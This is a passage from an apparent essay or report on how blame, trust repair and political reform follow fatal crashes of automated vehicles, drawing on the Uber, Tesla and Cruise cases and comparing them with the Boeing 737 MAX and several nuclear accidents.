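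The prediction about juries goes further than the data. In the nationally representative study, human and machine both scored in the high 60s, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 points. A difference that small would be unlikely to decide a trial. Real juries also hear days of evidence, and their verdicts have gone both ways. In 2023, a jury cleared Autopilot in the first trial over a death. Tesla's lawyer had argued that someone in the car must have turned the steering wheel (Fortune, 2023). The Benavides jury assigned Tesla the smaller share of responsibility but still imposed large punitive damages, so a company can face heavy pressure even when a jury mostly blames the driver.

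In other experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human driver. Hong, Wang and Lanz gave 284 people (a later review says 248) a story about a crash. The driver was either an AI or a human, and either female or male, and the victim either lived or died. Participants blamed the AI driver more, and they assigned more blame when the victim died. The driver's gender made no significant difference. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues had 206 people judge 18 traffic incidents, from near misses to major accidents. Those participants also usually blamed an autonomous system more than a human driver.

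These results can be reconciled with Awad and Levine's. Hong and Zhang compared a car driven by a machine with one driven by a human, whereas Awad and Levine asked about a car with both a machine and a human driver. Someone can think a robotaxi deserves more blame than a taxi driver would for the same mistake, and still excuse a machine whose human supervisor wasn't watching.

Hong's results also disagree with those of Stuart and Kneer, and this disagreement is harder to explain. In Stuart and Kneer's study, as described by Manoli and colleagues, 513 people read about a human, an AI or a corporation whose decision put others at risk. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer argue that people who see harm look for someone they can hold culpable, such as the human who created the system. Hong's participants rated only the driver, so those who were angry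 at the company may have blamed the driver instead. That would explain the disagreement, but the experiments also used different stories and questions, and these results alone don't show which difference mattered.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which participants who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more and tended to blame the company less. The researcher sometimes encouraged that impression by giving the AI a name, an age and a hobby. The experiment used stories about offences such as racist photo tagging, so the finding may apply better to chatbots than to cars.

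People can still blame the occupants of a car when none of them is supervising it. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of crashes involving fully automated cars, found that participants from China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. This was because participants expected the occupants to have foreseen what might happen if they used such a car, not because they thought the occupants had more control.

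The Texas crash of June 2026 shows why it matters whether the driver or the software was in control. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), the driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on and that he had changed the music and then passed out. The car was travelling at 73 mph, more than twice the legal limit, when it hit the house and killed a 76-year-old woman. If he overrode the system, as Tesla says and NTSB investigators found, only he made a mistake, and the experiments suggest that people will blame almost only him. If the software had still been controlling the speed, many people would have blamed Tesla as well, though probably less than they would blame a company whose car had nobody at the wheel.

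### Convicting the supervisor

Days after Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article on the case. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. On September 15, 2020, two and a half years after the crash, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

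Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, on July 28, 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court can reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completes probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

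The lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. The prosecution said she was watching a television show on a phone. The defence said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone. The difference matters because Uber would be partly responsible if its own messages had distracted her. Since she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which account was true. By then Uber had left the business, having announced the sale of its self-driving unit for $4 billion in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

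On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot when his Tesla left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021, and a judge later sentenced him. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car.

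He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him two years of probation. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* lists the other terms, including 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

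Both drivers avoided prison, but they had taken on different duties. Uber had trained Vasquez and was paying her to supervise an experimental car. Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, a product on sale to the public. Tesla told customers to supervise it, but critics said the company also implied that it could drive itself. Tesla had alternatives, since Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching the road and mostly confined their systems to freeways (Carrier Management, 2023). A freeway-only limit would have switched Autopilot off around where the Gardena car left the freeway, though the driver would still have had to notice and brake.

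### The human as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the public and the press blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water there was, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

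In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each time the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News stories focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other planes.

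Elish also describes a case in which operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of faulty software. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is publicized immediately, before anyone has investigated. The Tempe crash fits this well, because within days television stations were repeatedly showing video of Vasquez looking down.

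The prosecutor's remark about "one job" is a serious reply to this argument. The Air France pilots faced a sudden emergency with contradictory warnings, but Vasquez's task was simple, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had time to prevent the crash. She had control and failed to use it. Uber had a different kind of control because it decided how many people were in each car and how often anyone checked the video of its drivers. These choices affected how likely it was that a driver would at some point stop watching the road. Convicting Vasquez holds her accountable for her inattention but doesn't address Uber's part. Elish's concept is most useful for pointing out Uber's responsibility, and much less convincing as a reason to excuse Vasquez.

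Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, made a similar point about Gardena. He told the Associated Press that people should be held responsible for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but that engineers arguably should know that drivers will come to trust these systems too much.

### Settling before a jury decides

In civil cases, companies often settle before anyone decides whether they were at fault. In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash linked to its automation. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that sun glare had caused several cars to crash on an Arizona highway in 2023. Story, who was 71, got out of her car to help direct traffic, and a Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued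 Tesla and the driver. The terms of the settlement are secret, and the daughter's lawyer said she was "happy to put this behind her".

Tesla had settled similar cases before, including one in April 2024 with the family of the driver who died in the 2018 Mountain View crash (Fortune, 2024). Electrek writes that Tesla usually settles fatal cases just before a jury hears them and lost badly the one time it didn't, though this overlooks the jury that cleared Autopilot in 2023. Still, the Benavides verdict has surely made trials look riskier to Tesla.

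A settlement gives the family money without the risk of losing at trial, and spares them hearing about the death in court. The plaintiffs in the 2023 trial took that risk and lost. The Benavides family won, but Tesla was still appealing seven years after the crash. It would be unreasonable to expect a grieving family to go through a trial for the public's benefit.

But the settlement leaves the public without a jury's decision on how far Tesla's cameras, rather than the driver, were responsible for Story's death. Outsiders also don't know whether Tesla paid a large sum because it expected to lose or a small one to end a nuisance suit. A trial in the fire-truck case, which Tesla settled in September 2026, would have tested the company's advertising. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly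 misleading" and allowed claims over Elon Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla maintained that the driver had ignored its warnings, and the settlement left both arguments undecided.

A settlement does not stop a regulator from investigating. Story's death had led NHTSA to open an investigation of Full Self-Driving in 2024, and the agency moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect conditions that impaired its cameras until immediately before impact. Tesla said in April that it had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. Bloomberg also reconstructed the crash that killed Story, partly from videos and photographs obtained through public-records requests. Families and companies could keep the payment amount private and still release the car's speed, path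 and warnings, which matter more to other road users.

### Punishment, payment and trust

The driver's conviction did not reassure Lorena Ochoa, whose husband Gilberto Alcazar Lopez died in Gardena. She thought probation too lenient and wanted harsher consequences for Tesla as well. "They make cars that they know cause accidents, and they don't care," she told the Associated Press. She doubted Tesla's benevolence, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, and no sentence for the driver could have changed that. But one bereaved relative cannot represent the public, and she was judging whether the outcome was just rather than whether she would rely on the car.

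A conviction could still help drivers calibrate their trust in driver assistance. Experts saw the Gardena charges as a warning that drivers cannot rely on such systems to control the car and could face prosecution after a crash. A driver who takes that warning seriously will watch the road more closely, but another might conclude that only the convicted driver was at fault and keep trusting the system too much.

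Unlike punishing a driver, holding a company liable can change the product. Don Slavik, the lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, had little hope that even a big judgment would make Tesla improve its system, though he thought it might "after they get hit enough times". Regulators acted sooner, and in December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to improve the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention (Fortune, 2023). If damages lead to a safer design, people have a good reason to trust the car more. A secret payment gives them no such reason, because they cannot see what the company paid for or whether it changed anything.

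Neither the polls nor these blame experiments show which approach restores more trust. Awad and Levine asked who was to blame, but not whether people would feel safer if a court punished someone. Both drivers were sentenced in the summer of 2023, between two AAA surveys that found almost the same level of fear. The Cruise crash happened in the same interval and could easily have hidden a small reassuring effect from the sentences.

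## Repairing trust and returning the system to service

After a death, an operator usually has to win back some trust before its cars can return to the road. It can apologise, explain the failure, change the car or accept outside supervision. Experiments suggest that apologising helps after some kinds of failure and does harm after others, although most advice is to apologise first.

### Apologising and denying

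Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine they were hiring a senior tax accountant. In a videotaped interview, a recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

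Students generally trusted her more if she apologised when accused of ignorance and denied the charge when accused of dishonesty. Based on the squared standardised coefficients, whether her response suited the accusation accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in ratings of her integrity, 4 percent in students' willingness to hire her and 2 percent in the responsibilities they would give her. It had no clear effect on their general willingness to take a risk on her, the measure closest to trust itself.

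Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a single act. A player who hits one home run is still seen as able to hit after he strikes out, whereas people go on seeing someone who embezzled once as an embezzler, even after many honest months. Admitting a mistake therefore does little damage to trust, because competent people also make mistakes and a promise to improve is believable. Admitting dishonesty does more damage because it confirms something that people think an honest person would never do.

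In a second experiment, 444 students also read a state board's ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. They trusted her more after a denial if she was found innocent, and more after an apology if she was found guilty. But when the board found her guilty of the deliberate offence, students on most measures penalised a false denial hardly more than an honest apology. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and warned that it rewards lying. Neither response repaired trust completely, judging by the ratings a separate group of 71 students gave the applicant before and after hearing the accusation.

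Companies may benefit from denial too. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, had 282 students in Sweden read news stories about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. Denial led to better ratings of the company's integrity and benevolence than apology did, even when the story described hidden-camera footage of an executive handing over a bribe, but it made no difference to students' willingness to rely on the company. The students answered straight after reading, before a trial or further reporting could have disproved the denial.

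### When the operator also hid something

An operator whose car killed someone through a software fault, and whose staff then hid facts, has failed in both competence and integrity. It should apologise for the fault once it knows the cause. It should not deny the concealment, although the experimental results seem to support denial. A regulator can demand the car's recordings of what happened. The regulator will have to rely on the operator's reports for years, whereas Kim's students never met the accountant again. And if a false denial works, people will go on trusting an operator whose reports they should doubt. Denial makes sense for an operator that is innocent and can show it.

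Cruise tried to combine apology and denial in January 2024, three months after California suspended its permits for not disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In a public statement, Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for her injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. It also published its law firm's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In effect, Cruise apologised for handling the disclosure incompetently but denied being dishonest. Kim and colleagues point out that people could blame the same faulty tax return on incompetence or dishonesty, and that the explanation they choose largely decides whether they trust the person again. A company therefore has a strong interest in choosing the explanation itself, so outsiders should give more weight to an explanation from someone the company doesn't pay.

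Cruise's public messages may have done some good. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, by Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, analysed the company's posts on X after the crash and the public's replies. Replies were more favourable and more trusting when the posts suited the stage of the crisis and how far people held Cruise responsible at that point. This is only a correlation, and people who reply to a company's posts are not a representative sample of its potential passengers. We can also infer little from it about the regulators, who were judging Cruise's reports to them.

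### Four stages of repair

It is harder for a company than for a person to repair trust with a single statement, because many people and procedures usually contributed to the company's failure. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) proposes that organisations repair trust in four stages. Cruise went through a version of the first three.

| Stage | What the organisation should do | What Cruise did |
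|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Acknowledge the failure, express regret, promise an inquiry and stop any known danger | Corrected the press about the other driver, left out the dragging and kept its cars running |
| Diagnosis | Find the causes across the whole organisation and publish them, neither hastily nor late | Hired a law firm and an engineering firm, and published their reports within four months |
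| Reform | Apologise if at fault, compensate those harmed and fix what failed | Apologised, paid the victim, recalled its cars and replaced senior leaders |
| Evaluation | Check whether the reforms worked, then correct them | Closed before outsiders could judge the lasting results |

Gillespie and Dietz disagree with the case for denial. They argue that an organisation that has failed is by definition at least partly responsible, and that its employees often know enough to expose a false account.

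They also separate actions that constrain bad conduct, such as dismissals, new rules and audits, from actions that demonstrate good conduct, such as apologies and compensation. They expect demonstrations to work better after a failure of ability. After a failure of integrity, they expect constraints to work better, because a dishonest company can behave honestly for a while when it has a reason to. A robotaxi company can therefore restore confidence in its software with a period of safe driving, but to restore confidence in its reports it has to make concealment difficult, for example by giving a regulator direct access to crash recordings.

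Constraints that a company adopts voluntarily should restore more trust than those a government imposes, according to Gillespie and Dietz, because people can attribute compliance with imposed constraints to fear of penalties. But outsiders have less reason to rely on voluntary promises from a company that has misled its regulator. Such a company could volunteer for controls that it cannot later drop on its own, for example by asking the regulator to write them into its permit.

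The framework is a theory about employees' trust in their employer, and Gillespie and Dietz did not test it. Later work supports combining several measures but doesn't show which matters most. Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), in *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions*, reviewed six ways of restoring trust and concluded that no single one is reliable. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, studied a British utility that had manipulated data. They examined its investigations, explanations, apologies, penance and reforms together, so their study doesn't show what effect each one had.

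### Machines that say sorry

Researchers have also tested what happens when a machine responds to its own mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes a simulated warehouse where a person and a robot process ten boxes. The robot picks a box, and the person checks its serial number against a display. Sometimes the robot picks the wrong box, and the team loses time and points. The robot then apologises, denies responsibility, explains the error or promises to do better.

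In one experiment, 240 people worked with a robot that picked the wrong box three times. None of the four responses tested after these mistakes fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Denial worked worst, and there was little difference between the other three. This fits Kim's results, because picking the wrong box is a failure of competence and the participant had just watched it happen. The researchers, Esterwood and Lionel Robert, likened the result to "three strikes and you're out", but three was just the number of mistakes they tested, and with only ten boxes the robot had little chance to regain trust by working well.

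Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants to compare robots that tried to repair trust with robots that did nothing. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best. Trying to repair trust had a real effect overall, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

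*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) notes that a robot's promises can backfire if it fails again. An operator makes a similar promise when it says it has fixed a fault, as Waymo did before its cars drove into closed freeway lanes again.

How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on what it reveals. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner let the participant down and then explained why. Attributing the failure to an error repaired beliefs about the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but attributing it to a choice repaired only beliefs about ability. This is a problem for operators, because an apparent machine error often results from somebody's decision. Uber's car in Tempe didn't brake at once partly because Uber had programmed it to wait a second to avoid false alarms. An honest explanation has to include that choice, and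 people may reasonably think less of the company's priorities as a result.

*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response when a robot repeatedly let down the person it was working with. After a fatal crash, compensation goes to the victim's family, and most of the people whose trust the company needs receive nothing.

An experiment with self-driving cars comes closer to the real situation. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed people in Britain and Japan animations of a self-driving car that suffered a cyber attack. Trust in the car and the company dropped sharply, but less if the company responded well. The results were similar in both countries. They may not apply to a company whose own software killed someone, because a company that has been hacked is partly a victim.

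The failures in these experiments are tiny compared with a death. In the warehouse, a wrong box means losing a point and a few seconds, and the robot can make up for it by picking the right one next time, which is impossible after a death. If an apology barely repairs trust after a wrong box, a company should not expect much from one after a fatal crash. But the experiments mostly tested statements such as apologies. Operators can also change the car, let inspectors in and stay off the road until an outside party is satisfied. The evidence on those measures comes from a handful of real returns to service.

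### Uber's return to testing

Uber put its self-driving cars back on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, nine months after Elaine Herzberg's death, with Pennsylvania's permission. Each car had two employees in front. At first the cars drove a short route in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 25 mph. Uber had removed the one-second pause before emergency braking and now kept the Volvo's own braking system on. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. These changes addressed faults that the NTSB described in its November 2019 report.

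Investors regained confidence before the public did. In April 2019, Toyota, a SoftBank fund and the parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In AAA's survey that year, fear of self-driving cars was almost as high as it had been just after the fatal 2018 crash.

In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's ride business, and the company was under pressure to stop losing money, so the deal is weak evidence that distrust ended its return to testing. The return also doesn't show that the public would have accepted the cars, because Uber had resumed only limited tests and was not running a passenger service with them.

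### Cruise's return and closure

Nine people left Cruise in December 2023, including leaders in its legal, government affairs and safety teams. Its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications had already left. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer, and GM sent in experienced managers to help it deal with regulators and the public. In the spring of 2024, Cruise began driving cars manually in Phoenix, then started supervised automated driving there and later expanded to Dallas and Houston. In August, Uber agreed to offer rides in Cruise cars from 2025.

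GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business on December 10, 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM's explanation is believable because Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their self-driving venture Argo AI in 2022 without any comparable scandal. Uber's agreement with Cruise also shows that at least one large partner was willing to rely on the company again.

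But distrust had made the cost harder to bear. Cruise spent more than a year without driverless fares while still paying for engineers and cars, and its driverless permits in California remained suspended. Waymo, meanwhile, reached 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. Cost was probably GM's immediate reason for closing Cruise, but the suspension had increased what GM would have to spend to catch up. GM might have closed Cruise eventually even without the crash, but it seems less likely to have done so that December if Cruise had spent the year expanding alongside Waymo.

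### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best example of a complete return to service after a fault in automation killed people. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, responded to the first crash by reminding pilots of an emergency procedure. After the second, authorities around the world grounded the plane.

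The FAA lifted its grounding 20 months later, in November 2020, with conditions. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each stored plane without passengers first. Pilots needed new training, including simulator sessions. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of approving each new MAX for flight.

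Boeing's failure involved integrity as well as ability. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. The crashes had also damaged trust in the FAA, which had approved the original design. European regulators ran their own review and test flights before letting the plane return in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Because several authorities had checked the changes, travellers did not have to rely only on the word of Boeing or the FAA.

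After hearing about the MAX's safety problems, more than half of Americans in a December 2020 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they would be unlikely to fly on one, and 45 percent said they would still be unlikely to once it had been back in service for six months. Yet airlines were flying more than a thousand of the planes by the end of 2023. Passengers may have flown on them without regaining trust, since few people choose a flight by the type of plane and many may not have known what they were boarding.

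Travelers' response to a later failure suggests that some wariness remained. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in mid-air. The travel site Kayak reported a fifteenfold increase in the use of a filter for avoiding the plane, although from an unknown starting level. The FAA grounded 171 similar planes for inspection and stopped Boeing from increasing production. The panel had nothing to do with MCAS. Fixing MCAS had dealt with the cause of the two crashes, but it could not show that Boeing built its planes carefully.

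### What a credible return needs

A company should name the cause precisely enough for outsiders to tell which cars have the fault and when it could happen again. For example, it should say that the software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision, rather than blame "a rare combination of circumstances". Answering questions also helps. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 83 people videos of what the participants believed was a self-driving car. Those who received a written explanation and could ask follow-up questions understood the car's decisions better than those who received nothing. The study did not measure trust, but people who understand a fault can better judge whether a fix deals with it.

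Someone other than the operator should then test the fix and have the power to reject it. For a robotaxi, a regulator or test laboratory could re-create the fatal crash with a dummy and add variations that the company has not seen. Without these variations, engineers might unintentionally adjust the software to pass one known test. A company's own simulation is useful for finding mistakes, but it relies on the company's assumptions about what the sensors will detect.

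The fleet should also return in stages, and these must eventually include the conditions in which the person died. Uber's slow daytime laps in Pittsburgh were a sensible start, but they could not show that its car, traveling at 45 mph, would now stop for someone crossing a dark road. Passing that stage therefore could not have justified a full return.

Finally, the operator should publish in advance what would make it suspend the system again. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the plane. The public learned of this estimate only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. If the FAA had already published a limit on predicted risk, it would have had to ground the plane or explain publicly why it was making an exception.

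A robotaxi company should base its threshold on less serious failures, because it can't wait for deaths to show whether a fix has worked. Suppose Larkway, the imaginary company whose car lost sight of a cyclist in heavy rain, resumes testing with safety drivers. The old software lost sight of a cyclist once every 20,000 miles in rain, and Larkway says the new software does so no more than once every 100,000. Each time, the safety driver brakes and nobody is hurt. Over 100,000 rainy miles, Larkway should expect one failure if the fix works as promised and five if it changed nothing. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of stopping the tests under different rules.

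| Rule | Chance of stopping if the fix works | Chance of stopping if it changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 3 failures in 100,000 miles | 8% | 88% |
| Stop at 4 failures in 100,000 miles | 2% | 73% |
| Stop at 5 failures in 200,000 miles | 5% | 97% |

Allowing a fourth failure would spare Larkway some needless stops, but it would raise the chance of failing to detect a useless fix from 12 to 27 percent. Increasing the distance driven improves the test more than changing the limit does. Larkway should settle the rule before the first car goes out, because after three failures its managers will be tempted to discount one of them. For the same reason, an outside auditor should count the failures from the cars' recordings.

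If Larkway also hid facts after the death, the rule should cover its reporting too, so that one late or incomplete crash report could halt the expansion, however well the cars were driving. Publishing the rule also means that if Larkway stops after three failures, as it promised, people can see that it kept its word even though its software failed again.

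## Preparing for the politics that follow a death

Repairing trust can take an operator years, but legislators who want to change the law after a death usually have only weeks or months before attention moves on. That is seldom long enough to write a good law from scratch, so the law they pass depends heavily on drafts that existed before the death.

### How a death reaches the agenda

Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", which draw attention to a problem and often bring demands for a solution. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It harms people in a particular place or group, or shows that they could be harmed, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events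 "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe meets every part of the definition, but the 2016 Florida crash doesn't meet the last part, because federal regulators knew about it for weeks before they announced it. That may be another reason the polls hardly changed that summer.

The political scientist John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, explained how such an event can lead to policy change. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe his theory in *Multiple streams analysis*, three things develop separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out solutions, and politicians become willing to act. Policy changes when all three coincide, in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity, but most of these windows close before anyone uses them.

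The solution usually has to exist before the problem gets attention, because drafting is slow. Specialists circulate a proposal, hear objections and revise it until it seems workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists, the public and elected officials. Advocates then wait for a problem they can attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know a solution is available.

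*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI policy, gives three American examples of policy drafts that were ready before a crisis. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. After September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. All three are successes, and the essay doesn't count the drafts that were never used. The drafts also came from people in or close to government, so they are weak evidence that outside advocates could do the same.

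A bill drafted before a death can also fail after it. When Herzberg died, the US Senate was considering a bill that would have let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road. Several Democratic senators had already objected to its safety provisions. The crash gave them a stronger argument, and the bill lapsed at the end of 2018.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining a law afterwards than at predicting one, because anyone can say that a policy window was open once a law has passed. Researchers published 311 substantial applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, but few stayed close to his original concepts. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. The theory does support the more modest advice that people who want a law should have a draft ready before a death, because there won't be time to write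 one afterwards.

### Why most deaths change nothing

Many deaths never become focusing events because the public and officials don't learn of them at the same time. For example, the three Tesla deaths that came to light through redacted federal records never alarmed both groups at once. Other deaths attract attention but reveal no failure that a government could correct. In Dallas, a speeding human driver threw a man into a Waymo that had nearly stopped, and no obvious change to the rules for robotaxis would have saved him.

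Even a shocking event often does not create an opportunity to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that such opportunities tend to arise as experience of the same problem builds up, sometimes in neighbouring places, rather than from single events. The Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but Congress had been deadlocked over the issue for years, so the arguments and bills were already familiar. By this account, the fourth or fifth death from a similar cause may matter more than the first, provided someone has noticed the similarity.

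Attention can also make agreement harder. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly disputed issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. When legislators do pass something, they may only give more money to existing programmes without checking whether they work, so a new law is poor evidence that anyone has learned from a death.

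### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a better test than any single crash because people in many countries heard of the same accidents, but their governments reacted differently.

| Accident | Country | Situation beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | United States | Many reactors, with orders already falling | Stricter operator training and emergency planning, and an industry inspection body |
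| | Sweden | Parties split over nuclear power, with an election due | A referendum and a slow phase-out, later reversed |
| | France | A large building programme under way | Sent observers and kept building |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet Ukraine | Secrecy and little lawful opposition | An environmental movement, then a halt to new reactors from 1990 to 1993 |
| | West Germany | A strong protest movement and Greens in parliament | A new environment ministry, but no phase-out law until 2002 |
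| | Italy | A small nuclear programme | A referendum in 1987, then closure of every plant |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Germany | An earlier phase-out law, protests and a growing renewables industry | A phase-out by 2022 |
| | France | About three-quarters of electricity from nuclear power | Extra protection for vital safety systems |
| | United States | The world's largest nuclear output | Safety reviews and little change in energy policy |

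The severity of a nuclear accident doesn't explain how countries respond politically. Three Mile Island released very little radiation but led Sweden to hold a referendum on nuclear power, while West Germany kept running its reactors after Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe.

Party competition was a major reason for Sweden's referendum. The Center Party had opposed nuclear power since 1973 and left the governing coalition over it in 1978, according to NTI's *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out*. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum. All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026) quotes research showing that he changed his mind about the referendum after a week of heavy coverage of the American accident, because he feared losing antinuclear voters to the Center Party in that September's election. The other parties agreed to a referendum within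 hours. It took place in March 1980, which kept the decision out of the election campaign.

Sweden's referendum on nuclear power did not let voters choose to keep it permanently. Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant* explains that two of the three options promised to phase it out as fast as the need for electricity allowed. The vote settled a dispute between parties but did not decide how the country would replace the power. Sweden then finished reactors it had already planned, and parliament dropped the phase-out three decades later.

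In Soviet Ukraine, much of the political damage from Chernobyl came from concealment. The authorities hid the scale of the disaster and went ahead with the May Day parades. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ukraine* describes how environmental slogans soon became demands for truth and sovereignty, and how rallies strengthened the movement that later led the country towards independence. People had lost trust in the state as well as in the reactor. But in 1993, independent Ukraine was short of energy and lifted its ban on new reactors, and it has relied heavily on nuclear power ever since.

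### What Germany had before Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) compares the responses of the United States, France and Germany. Engineers in all three countries gave similar advice. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission judged German plants much safer than the Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy. Germany still went beyond the modest reforms that France made, so the technical findings did not decide its policy.

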